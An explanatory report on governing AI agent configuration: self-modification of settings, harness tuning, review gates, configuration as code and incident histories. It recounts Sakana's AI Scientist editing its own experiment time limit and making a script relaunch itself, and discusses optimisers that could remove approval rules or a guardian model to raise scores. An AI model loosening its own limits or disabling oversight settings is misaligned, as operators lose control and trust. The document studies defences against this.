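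xAI promised to publish its prompts, monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. Publication helps outsiders notice a bad instruction, as it did in February, but only after it has taken effect. In July, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) linked the May update to Holocaust denial by Grok as well, and asked the company which of the promised checks it had actually put in place.

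## When an agent can change its own settings

An agent with the same console access as an engineer can change its own settings. This is a form of indirect self-modification, in which an agent changes what will govern its later behaviour without editing its reviewed source code. The agent might also add a line to an instruction file that loads in every session, or save a note to long-term memory. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents able to run code can write new functions or create lasting tools, and so gain abilities that nobody anticipated when the agents were designed. A to-do list for the current task doesn't count as self-modification, because its effect ends with the task.

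Suppose the online shop's support agent concludes that customers dislike waiting for order lookups, and that a 10-second timeout would be better than 30. The new value could take effect in four ways:

| Route | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | The agent writes 10 into a file that its harness reads | The agent |
| Flag or deployment service | The agent calls the service, which sends the value to every copy of the agent | The agent, within the service's access rules |
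| Proposal | The agent suggests 10 and an engineer applies it | The engineer |
| Optimiser | A tuning program tries several timeouts and keeps the one that scores best | Whoever chose the score and the permitted values |

The source code is the same in all four cases. An optimiser's choice depends heavily on the score it is given. If the shop rewards short conversations, the 10-second setting could score best because customers leave quickly once the agent tells them their orders don't exist.

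### Why a gate on source code is incomplete

The case against relying on code review alone has four steps:

1. A review gate secures an agent's behaviour only if every change that can alter the behaviour has to pass through it.
2. Settings alter behaviour.
3. People or programs can write some settings without review.
4. A gate on source code alone therefore does not secure the agent's behaviour.

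The audit of Gemini CLI supports the second step, since changing the mode alone let the agent do far more without the user. The third step is true of most consoles and of settings files in a developer's home directory, but an organisation could make it false by locking them. The conclusion is only that code review, which still catches bad code, can't establish how the agent will behave under settings the reviewers never saw.

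The argument applies equally to changes people make, but an agent adds two problems. An agent that writes its own settings also approves them, so no one else checks the change. Its mistakes also last longer. An agent that misreads a web page may handle one task badly, but if it saves its wrong conclusion as a setting, the mistake affects later tasks too.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out a related problem with access control. An administrator grants access to an agent with a particular prompt and set of tools. If the agent then installs a plug-in, the running agent is no longer the one the administrator approved.

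### Do settings only choose among reviewed options?

The main objection is that reviewers have already read the code behind every option, so a setting can only select behaviour that they approved.

This is a good argument for using a number with enforced bounds. If the shop's code rejects any timeout below 20 seconds or above 60, and the team has tested the agent across that range, the agent can safely choose a value within it. The reviewers approved the range instead of a single number. The bounds must be stored where the agent can't change them, and they must account for a value's effects as well as its format. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, refuses to start if its configuration contains an unknown key or an invalid value. A check like that would reject a timeout of "ten", but it would accept 10 unless someone had set a higher minimum.

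The objection fails when a setting refers to something by name, because its contents can change after reviewers approve the name. For example, OpenClaw can load an edited skill on the agent's next turn. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises operators to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

It also fails for combinations that nobody has tested. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, describe tuning a Python version of Codex at JPMorgan Chase. Over several rounds, a person and an agent added features to the harness, many of them from published research, and ran 89 terminal tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano:

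| Configuration | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| All added features off | 15 |
| Five features on | 17 |
| The same five, plus a step in which the model reviews its own answer | 13 |
| The same five, plus three other published features | 12 |

In the last configuration, one feature shortened long tool outputs and another saved outputs for reuse. The first feature ran before the second, so the agent later retrieved summaries when it needed exact lines. Both features worked as their developers intended, and a reviewer who read them separately could have approved both. Sengupta and Wang acknowledge that a difference of five tasks is near the limit of what chance could produce, but they saw it again in separate runs and used the logs to trace it to this interaction.

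### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known early example of an agent changing its own limits comes from Sakana AI, a research company that worked with two universities on a system to automate machine-learning research. The system, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), generates ideas, tests them in experiments and writes papers about the results. The developers limited each experiment to two hours. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), after one experiment hit that limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made a script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

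Sakana AI described the system as modifying its own execution script, which makes the episode sound more deliberate than it probably was. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) explains that the system normally has a coding assistant edit a file called `experiment.py` up to five times. The time limit it changed appears to have been in that file. If so, the system was editing a file it was supposed to edit, and the released instructions include no rule against changing the limit. It may have treated the timeout as another error to fix. In the 2025 evaluation, it failed to carry out five of twelve ideas because of coding errors, so confusion is at least as plausible an explanation as a plan to gain resources.

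Whatever the explanation, the developers meant the limit to constrain the system but apparently made the mistake of storing it where the system could rewrite it. In the code that Sakana AI released, a separate program enforces the limit, and the system's task does not include editing that program.

### The same change with permission

*Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific problems that can revise its own set-up as it works. The agent made its first revision after a median of four attempts, and a typical run included 11 revisions. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to spread points so that no three form a small triangle, its best result went 35 attempts without improving. It then improved after the agent began basing the computing time for each follow-up attempt on the budget of the earlier attempt it built on. One run isn't enough to show that this revision caused the improvement.

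Organon's agent and Sakana AI's AI Scientist both changed how much computing time a later run would get. Organon's designers had allowed their agent to change that setting, while Sakana AI's designers had intended the setting in their system to stay fixed. Ordinary optimisation and unwanted self-modification work by the same mechanism, so to tell them apart, a monitor needs a record of who may change each setting as well as which settings changed.

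The usual mathematical definition of harness optimisation contains no such record. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines it as keeping a model M fixed and revising its harness H to maximise the expected task score:

max over H of J(M, H), where J(M, H) = E[r(τ, x)].

Here x is a task, τ is the full record of the agent's run and r is the score. H includes everything that controls the model's inputs and tool use, so it can include an approval rule as well as the wording of a prompt. If waiting for approval makes some tasks time out, and r counts only completed tasks, the highest-scoring harness may be one without the approval rule. To prevent this, developers can fix some settings in H, such as the approval rule, and let the optimiser change only the rest.

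### What automatic tuning does

*HarnessFlow* (2026) distinguishes *HARBOR*, a tuning method that searches over settings, from methods such as Meta-Harness that rewrite the harness's code. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads earlier versions of the harness with their scores and execution records, then proposes a new version. Teams that review all code would presumably review the rewritten harness, but they could miss new flag values from *HARBOR*.

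Sengupta and Wang's program predicts the pass rate of each configuration from earlier results and tries promising ones within a budget. It considers a configuration c only if

μ(c) − kσ(c) ≥ R₀ − δ,

where μ(c) is the predicted pass rate, σ(c) is the uncertainty in that prediction, k sets how cautious the program is, R₀ is the pass rate with all added features off, and δ is the largest acceptable drop. They call this a safety constraint, but it protects only the pass rate. The harness also has a flag for a "guardian" model that assesses the risk of actions. Sengupta and Wang did not tune that flag in their experiment. If someone added it to the search, the constraint would not stop the program from turning the guardian off.

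The program chose a configuration with two features on, which passed 17 tasks, matching the best result from manual tuning. Its five full-scale trials averaged 16.6 passes, against 15 with everything off, a gain well within the noise. One of the two features, a memory of earlier sessions, never retrieved anything because each task ran in a fresh container that lacked the saved data. Once someone fixes the storage, the same setting could start to change the agent's behaviour, though the tests used to justify it never measured the effect of a working memory.

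Other projects claim larger benefits. The title of *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) advertises agents that are 90% cheaper. But Wang and colleagues, cited in *SoL-Pi* (2026), found limited gains on tasks the optimiser had not used, and warned that improvements look larger when the search and the final test share tasks.

### Letting the agent propose and a separate program decide

An organisation can let an agent suggest changes without letting it approve them. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a harness that does this for written rules of behaviour:

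1. The harness scores each turn and looks for a stalled or worsening task.
2. The agent reads the evidence and writes a rule intended to prevent the problem.
3. A separate program replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent previously did something well.
4. It keeps the rule if a target score rises by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score falls by that much.

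The agent can't edit the evaluator, the replay cases or the approval record. Across 16 runs, 420 rules passed replay and 383 failed. Of the rules that failed, 211 had fixed the original failure but made a protected case worse. A gate that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have approved these 211 too, and they would have made up a third of the 631 approved rules.

That third may be an overestimate. A replay can score five sessions on five measures, and any of those 25 scores could fall by chance. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling, the gate would reject a harmless rule 53% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree. But two protected cases will miss many real side effects.

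The gate also rejected nothing in four runs on Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible and it used a weaker test of whether the failure recurred in later sessions. Agents with the full system scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were statistically clear. The experiment didn't include an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from the gate. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

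Rules that pass individually may still do harm together. In one set of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent went from 0.017 ahead of the unmodified agent to 0.016 behind it as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues examined five such trends, and three of the other four were upward, so luck may explain part of this decline.

Reversing a change may not undo its effects. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories, then restored the original text. The agent's decisiveness score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The test used five tasks and one small model. The memories came from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and no comparison group gathered the same memories under the original description, so the users'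 preferences alone might account for the remaining shift. Either way, the operator has the same practical problem, because restoring an earlier settings file leaves newer memories in place.

### Taking away write access

The account and credentials an agent acts under should therefore not have write access to the settings that constrain it, including its permission rules, sandbox, spending limits and the tests used to judge its proposals. The agent should also be unable to edit the list of settings that are off limits.

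Existing products only partly prevent agents from changing their own settings. According to Anthropic, most Claude Code modes never automatically approve writes to protected paths, but the mode that bypasses permissions allows them without a prompt. Requiring approval is a weaker safeguard than withholding write permission, because an operator can turn off the prompt for convenience.

OpenClaw has become stricter about which settings an agent can change. Its developers once kept a list by hand of settings that were off limits, but the list did not keep up with new settings, so they replaced it with a short list of permitted changes, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026). By October 2026, the agent's configuration tool could only read settings, and the agent had to request changes through a separate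 helper. A person had to approve these requests in restricted sessions, but not in sessions with full access. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* also describes a list of permitted tools that only the deployment's owner supplies and that changes only when the system restarts.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change to these would invalidate the credentials until someone approved the agent again. This could catch a change however it was made, but an agent that saves a memory in every conversation would need constant reapproval. Leaving memory out of the fingerprint would avoid this, but would miss the kind of drift that Tallam describes. The paper also suggests requiring reapproval only after significant changes in capability.

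In seven of Organon's runs, no attempt beat the starting program until the agent had revised its own set-up, so removing its write access entirely would have prevented all the progress in those runs. A narrower restriction would prevent less progress, for example by letting Organon's agent divide computing time among its attempts but not raise the total. An optimiser can also learn from failures without being allowed to change the limits, and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* found that its tuning agent did better with full failure records than with heavily condensed ones.

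The shop's agent could likewise choose any timeout from 20 to 60 seconds without approval. If the order database slowed one night and lookups took 70 seconds, the agent could diagnose the problem and propose a higher maximum, but the lookups would keep failing until an engineer approved it.

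## Configuration as code

Configuration as code means keeping settings in versioned files and reviewing, testing and deploying every change to them as you would a change to source code. A web console can fit this practice if clicking "Save" opens a proposal to change a versioned file instead of changing the live value.

### One routing rule from draft to record

Suppose the online shop's support agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, all on one expensive model. An engineer wants to send simple questions about orders to a cheaper model, so she writes a rule that selects it whenever the customer's first message contains an order number. Her first draft has several mistakes.

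1. She edits the routing file in the repository and opens a pull request. The version history now holds the old rule, the new one and her reason. This step finds no mistakes by itself, but the later steps depend on it. It covers only what is in the file, so an environment variable on one server could still override the rule.
2. A schema check compares the file with a list of permitted keys, types and ranges. She typed a timeout as "30s" where the schema requires a number, so the check fails and she corrects it. The check can't tell whether 30 is a sensible value.
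3. A policy check tests the whole configuration against rules that the company has written as code. One rule requires an exact version for every model, and her draft names `small-latest`, which could mean a different model next month. She replaces it with an exact version. A policy check misses any danger that nobody has written a rule about.
4. An evaluation runs the agent under the new settings on 300 saved conversations. The cheaper model often mishandles refunds, and customers who want a refund also give their order number. She narrows the rule to exclude them. The evaluation misses any situation that the saved conversations don't contain.
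5. A colleague reads the change and the evaluation results. He knows that another vendor hosts the cheaper model, and that the shop's privacy notice doesn't mention that vendor. She switches to a copy of the model at the shop's existing vendor, and the evaluation runs again. A colleague can miss anything he doesn't know or think to ask about.
6. A staged rollout applies the rule to 5% of the matching conversations and then to more. All goes well until it reaches 50%, when the vendor's rate limit starts to reject requests in the busy evening hours. A rollout misses harm that takes longer to appear than the rollout lasts.
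7. The deployment system detects that rejected requests have passed the limit she set, and restores the old rule without waiting for anyone. It can act only on what it measures, and it can't take back replies that customers have already received.
8. The system stores the version, the approver, the evaluation results and the reversal. Each conversation's log also names the configuration version that applied. The record prevents nothing, but if a customer complains three weeks later, the shop can find out which rule was in force.

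The evaluation in step 4 works only if someone breaks the results down by topic. Suppose 30 of the 300 conversations concern refunds, and the agent's successes on those fall from 27 to 18. The overall score drops from 270 to 261, or three percentage points, which chance could easily produce. In the refund conversations alone, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than 2% of the time.

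Similar arithmetic determines how long each stage of the rollout should last. The narrowed rule applies to about 4,000 conversations a day, so the 5% stage covers about 200 a day, and the other 95% serve as the comparison group. If the new rule raised the share of failed order lookups from 2% to 6%, the shop would need about 280 conversations under the rule, or a day and a half, to detect the change reliably. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% would take about 2,000 conversations, or ten days. A one-hour stage covers about eight conversations, which is too few to detect much besides a crash.

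### Why review needs an evaluation beside it

In March 2026, an error that made Claude Code repeatedly clear the model's old reasoning passed both human and automated code review at Anthropic. Reviewers can check whether a change looks right, but someone often has to run the agent to find out how the change affects the model's behavior.

Running the agent isn't always enough to catch an error. Anthropic's tests also missed this one because it appeared only in an idle session. An evaluation has to reproduce the conditions under which the setting matters. Testing the shop's routing rule, for example, requires conversations in which a customer asks where an order is and demands a refund three messages later.

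In *Governing agents in GitHub Enterprise*, GitHub recommends reading a few session transcripts after any change to an agent's instructions, set-up or tools. This takes little effort and adds to what a test score shows, since a reader may notice that an agent repeats itself even when it passes. GitHub also warns that different environments support different instruction files, so an agent may behave differently in each, even with the same repository. Teams should evaluate the agent in every environment where they use it.

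### Baselines, drift and the reconciliation loop

Once the shop has approved a configuration, it needs a fixed description of what it approved. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, calls this a release baseline. The baseline lists the exact revision of every part, and nobody can edit it after publication. The shop's baseline might include revision 14 of the routing file, revision 9 of the system prompt, one version of the model and one release of the harness.

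A baseline matters most when something goes wrong. Knight Capital's staff restored only the old code. If they had restored a baseline that covered both code and flag values, they would have returned to a combination that had already worked.

Configuration drift is a difference between the approved settings and those in use. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP01 Establish consistent configuration management practices* recommends an alert when copies of an agent run different configuration versions. According to AWS, persistent drift usually means a rollout stopped partway or someone overrode a value by hand and forgot about it.

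Comparing version numbers will miss some overrides. If a server loads version 14 and an environment variable then replaces the model, the server still reports version 14. A better check is to read the values each running copy is using, after all precedence rules have applied, and compare them with the baseline.

A reconciliation loop goes further and corrects the drift:

1. It reads the approved baseline.
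2. It collects the values in force from each running copy.
3. It compares the two.
4. It restores the approved value wherever they differ, or alerts a person if restoring it could interrupt work in progress.
5. It waits for a set time and starts again.

*Robotron top down network management at facebook scale* describes a system that monitors network devices for drift from their intended state. Facebook had used it since 2008 on tens of thousands of devices.

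A loop limits how long a wrong value lasts but doesn't prevent the initial change. If the loop runs every five minutes and an agent acts every five seconds, a loosened permission could allow 60 actions before the loop tightens it again. Permission settings therefore need restricted write access as well. The loop also enforces whatever the approved file contains, so a mistake in that file reaches every copy and returns each time someone corrects a copy by hand.

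### Emergency changes

The same persistence can undo an emergency fix. Suppose the cheaper model starts giving customers other people's addresses at 3:00 a.m. The engineer on call uses the console to switch all conversations back to the expensive model, but at 3:05 the loop restores the faulty rule.

An emergency procedure avoids this by making the exception visible to the loop:

1. The engineer applies the change with a special command that requires a reason and notifies the team.
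2. The command accepts, from one person alone, only a value that has worked before or one that restricts the agent further. Anything else needs a quick approval from a second person on call.
3. The loop treats the change as a temporary exception, with an expiry time of perhaps eight hours.
4. Before it expires, someone puts the permanent fix through the ordinary steps.
5. The team reviews the emergency change the next day, including whether it was an emergency at all.

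Automatic expiry keeps temporary values from becoming permanent, but it can also bring back the original fault if nobody has dealt with it by the time the value expires. A temporary value that loosens a limit, such as a higher spending cap, should expire on time even if that interrupts the agent. One that tightens a limit should stay until a person reviews it, because forgetting to remove it usually does less harm.

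People also need to reach the emergency command during an outage. During its 2025 outages, Cloudflare found that its own security systems kept staff out of the tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems had gone down with the network. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to access 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on April 7, 2026. An AI reviewer in a deployment system can create a similar problem. If the reviewer and the agent run on the same vendor's model, an outage at the vendor could block the change that would move the agent to another vendor.

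### Facebook's system

Facebook published an early large-scale account of configuration as code in a 2015 paper. The company's engineers changed configuration thousands of times a day, more often than they deployed code, according to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a researcher's summary of the paper.

The main tool, Configerator, combined version control, code review, automated tests on live servers and distribution. An earlier summary with the same title, *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), explains how the live tests worked. Each setting had a test plan, which was itself a piece of configuration. The first phase might try the new value on 20 servers and the second on a cluster of thousands. For each phase, the plan listed the measurements to watch and the condition for passing. One condition was that the click-through rate on servers with the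 new value be no more than a set percentage below the rate on servers with the old one. Both groups ran at the same time, so a quiet evening would lower both rates and would not be mistaken for a fault.

Facebook's engineers often wrote short programs to generate settings instead of typing the values. According to the abstract of a 2016 talk at PyCon, a Python conference, Facebook saved the program and the generated values in the same commit. Reversing the commit therefore restored exactly the old values, whereas rerunning an old program might have produced different ones if something it relied on had changed. The reversal still went through tests and review.

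According to the abstract, a new value can still have unexpected side effects despite all the validation, and sending out a broken one quickly can cause outages. This remained a problem for years. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes Configerator delivering changes to every server within seconds, and covers how to recover when a bad change passes validation and disables the tools for undoing it. Meta had built its tools early, but extending one protection mechanism to more configuration changes took several years, as an engineer recounts in the company's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*.

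### Cloudflare's remedies and their state in 2026

Cloudflare's main addition after its 2025 outages is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the effect and automatically reverses the change if the measurements worsen. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it alone, and many didn't. Teams can choose what to put in a package, such as a data file like the one behind the November outage or a switch like the one behind the December outage.

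Cloudflare also changed its programs so that when they can't read a new configuration, they keep using the last good one if possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good version is available, the program fails open or closed, whichever Cloudflare judged less harmful for that service. Under this rule, the programs would have kept using the previous bot-detection file when they received the oversized one on November 18.

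Failing stale suits a routing table or a list of bot traits. It is riskier for an agent's permissions, because the unreadable file may revoke a permission that the agent would keep under the old file. If the harness can't read a new permission file, it should stop the affected tool and alert someone.

Cloudflare also wrote engineering rules based on lessons from the outages. An AI reviewer checks all code changes against the rules and calls for an extra human review when it finds a possible violation. Cloudflare claims the rules would have caught the causes of both outages before release. That may well be true, but the company wrote them after it knew the causes, so the claim is weak evidence that the rules will catch future faults.

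The December 2025 plan included a promise to cover all production systems by the end of March 2026. The May 1 completion report is worded more cautiously, with internal configuration changes no longer reaching the network instantly "in most cases". This may just be careful wording, or there may be real exceptions.

The programme also caused an outage on February 20, which Cloudflare (2026) traced to a change that automated the removal of customers' blocks of internet addresses from its network. Staff had been handling these removals by hand, and the automation was part of the work to make such changes safer. Replacing a risky manual process can be dangerous during the switch, even if it is the right decision in the long run.

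Configuration faults have continued since the programme ended. According to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026), a badly assembled set of security certificates broke connections to some sites from May 31 to June 3, and the same kind of fault returned on June 5 for about ten hours. Both incidents affected only some sites, so they were much smaller than the 2025 outages. But because the fault returned within a week, the first repair seems not to have removed the cause.

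### Guidance and designs for agents

AWS applies the practice to agents. It recommends storing the settings that agents read while running, such as the model, the available tools and rate limits, in a central, versioned location. It also recommends checking settings against a schema before deployment, then deploying routine changes gradually and emergency changes immediately. Its list does not include approval by a second person or an evaluation of the agent before the rollout.

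GitHub advises companies to require human review for changes to agents' instruction files, skills and MCP settings, and to enforce this with repository rules. A list of approved MCP servers is a weaker control. GitHub acknowledges that the list matches servers by name, that people can bypass it, and that it doesn't apply to GitHub's cloud agent.

Quessadda-Vial, who works at the consultancy PwC, focuses more on how a change to one part affects the rest. She compared five platforms for running applications built on language models and found that all kept versions of prompts, but none offered a fixed baseline of the whole configuration. In her model, each prompt, tool, policy and agent is an item with numbered revisions. A revision can only move forward through six stages: draft, validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived. Any edit creates a new revision, which starts as a draft.

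The model also records which items depend on which. When someone revises a prompt, the prompt gets the impact state "local", and the agents and workflows that depend on it become "propagated". An update function applies this rule across the whole set of items, over and over:

ι⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Prop(ι⁽ᵏ⁾),

where ι⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of every item's impact state after k rounds. The process stops when a round changes nothing. It must stop eventually, because states can only move up a fixed scale and there are finitely many items. An item marked "propagated" isn't necessarily broken, but someone should evaluate it again before relying on it.

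In the shop's case, adding a routing rule would mark the support agent as affected and last month's refund tests as out of date. This would be a useful reminder, but it covers only recorded dependencies, so it could miss two features that interfere with each other through the prompt. The model also leaves each organisation to define good quality and sufficient evidence. It guarantees that the same inputs produce the same verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

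The control plane that Madatha proposed in June 2026 is closer to a working product. It sits above coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and all its checks are ordinary code rather than judgements by a model:

- When a developer installs an agent definition, the program computes a fingerprint of the file and refuses the installation if the fingerprint doesn't match the approved one.
- A lockfile records what the developer installed and where it came from.
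- Each definition belongs to one of five permission levels, and installation fails if it asks for a tool above its level.
- A log records every change, with a fingerprint for each entry.

Madatha acknowledges the limits of this design. The default lockfile reveals accidental damage but not deliberate forgery by a program running under the same user account. One definition can produce files for seven harnesses, but several do little or nothing to enforce the permissions in the file.

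The control plane also measures how far a prompt has drifted from its last reviewed version. It treats each version as a set of words, A and B, and calculates

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words in both versions divided by the number in either. A result of 0.80 or more counts as low risk, and one below 0.60 makes the automated checks fail. Madatha chose these limits by judgement and hasn't tested whether they predict changes in behaviour.

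Jaccard similarity between two versions of a prompt probably doesn't predict well how much the agent's behavior will change. Madatha calculates that adding ten new words to a prompt of 100 distinct words gives a score of 0.909, which counts as low risk, but ten words are enough to add "issue any refund the customer asks for without checking first". The measure also ignores how often a word appears. If a prompt contains "not" five times and someone deletes one of them, the score stays at 1. A team would do better to require review for any change to the wording and use the score only to decide what to read first.

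### Conformance tests and better outcomes

Madatha ran 45 conformance tests, which check whether a mechanism does what its design specifies. The control plane rejected all 10 files that had been altered after approval, all 15 definitions that specified too many tools, and all 20 forbidden commands or file paths. Madatha stresses that these results do not show how well the system works in practice, because the test inputs were built to match the detectors. Quessadda-Vial's evaluation likewise concerns the model itself, testing whether configurations from three agent frameworks still contain the information the model needs after they are converted.

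To show that the practice improves outcomes, a study would have to find that teams using it have fewer or smaller failures than similar teams that don't. Neither paper makes this comparison, and neither does Cloudflare's account.

Such a study would be hard for most organisations. Suppose one configuration change in 1,000 causes an outage, and the review pipeline cuts that to one in 2,000. Detecting the improvement reliably would take about 47,000 changes in each group. A team that makes 2,000 changes a year would need more than 23 years to supply one group. A company with thousands of changes a day could collect enough in a month or two, but half of those changes would have to skip the pipeline. The evidence for configuration as code therefore comes mostly from incidents where a specific missing step would have caught the fault. These incidents are decent evidence for validation and staged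 rollouts, but weaker evidence for the pipeline as a whole.

### Four objections

Engineers often object that review slows down urgent fixes. The emergency procedure mostly solves this problem by letting one person restore an old value at once. The problem remains for urgent fixes that are new and not restrictive, such as a rewritten prompt that stops the agent from giving wrong safety advice, because a second person on call has to read the change quickly and may miss something.

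Reviewers may approve values whose effect they can't predict. Few people could say what raising a routing threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 will do. Attaching evaluation results makes the review easier, because the reviewer can judge whether the tests cover the situations that matter and whether the measured trade-off is acceptable. But reviewers may then approve anything with a passing score. Asking the author to state beforehand what the change should improve, and what it might harm, gives the reviewer something to compare the results with.

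Secrets should stay outside the repository, and personal settings will too. Madatha found text resembling a credential in the configuration files of about 3% of the repositories studied. The versioned file can contain a secret's name and version while an encrypted store holds its value, so reviewers can see that a password changed without seeing the password. An organisation can review the limits on personal settings instead of each developer's choices. A developer may then choose any approved model but can't turn off the sandbox. Her private instructions to the agent will still go unreviewed, which is tolerable as long as the agent can't do anything serious without a permission that someone has reviewed.

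The hardest objection to configuration as code is that a customer can manage all its own settings this way and still have no say over the default effort, the classifiers or the routing on the vendor's servers. Pinning exact model versions helps, as does a contract that requires notice of changes. The customer can also run its evaluation every week with its own settings held constant, so that a sudden drop in scores suggests the vendor changed something. A few hundred test conversations will reveal only large changes, though. For smaller ones, the customer has to rely on the vendor to manage its changes well and be honest about failures.

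### How much review each setting needs

Sending every setting through all eight steps would waste time on trivial changes and encourage people to avoid the process. Reviewing settings in proportion to the harm they can do is more practical. One possible division looks like this:

| Level | Example settings | Before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Colour theme, notifications, how much detail the screen shows | Nothing beyond a schema check |
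| Routine | Neighbouring effort levels, a timeout within tested bounds, the order of backup servers | Schema and policy checks, automated evaluation, staged rollout |
| Significant | A routing rule, the system prompt, a new model version, a tool that reads customer data | All of the above, plus approval by a second person |
| Critical | Permission rules, the sandbox, spending limits, safety fallbacks, what happens when an approval request times out | All of the above, plus a second approver responsible for security, and no write access for the agent |

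People shouldn't choose the level of their own changes, since most think their changes are routine. Software can assign the level by looking up the setting's name in a list, which is itself a critical setting. A setting that isn't on the list should count as critical until someone classifies it, because new harness versions add settings faster than people update lists.

As with safety switches, a change that restricts the agent needs less review beforehand than one that lifts a restriction. But restrictions can also do harm. For example, an agent that loses access to the order database may start guessing. Restrictions should therefore go out in stages, except in an emergency.

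This could save a lot of time. The earlier team, with 2,000 changes a year, would need 333 hours to give every change a ten-minute review. If 180 of the changes are significant and 20 are critical, spending 20 minutes on each significant change and having two approvers spend an hour each on every critical one would take 100 hours. The changes that could do the most damage would get far more attention than before, and the other 1,800 would still go through automated checks.

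This division relies on people correctly predicting the consequences of a change, and sometimes they won't. Cloudflare's staff thought that turning off an internal testing tool couldn't affect customers, and many teams would have classed it as routine. Changes at a lower level should therefore need fewer reviewers but still roll out in stages, except for personal settings that affect only one user.
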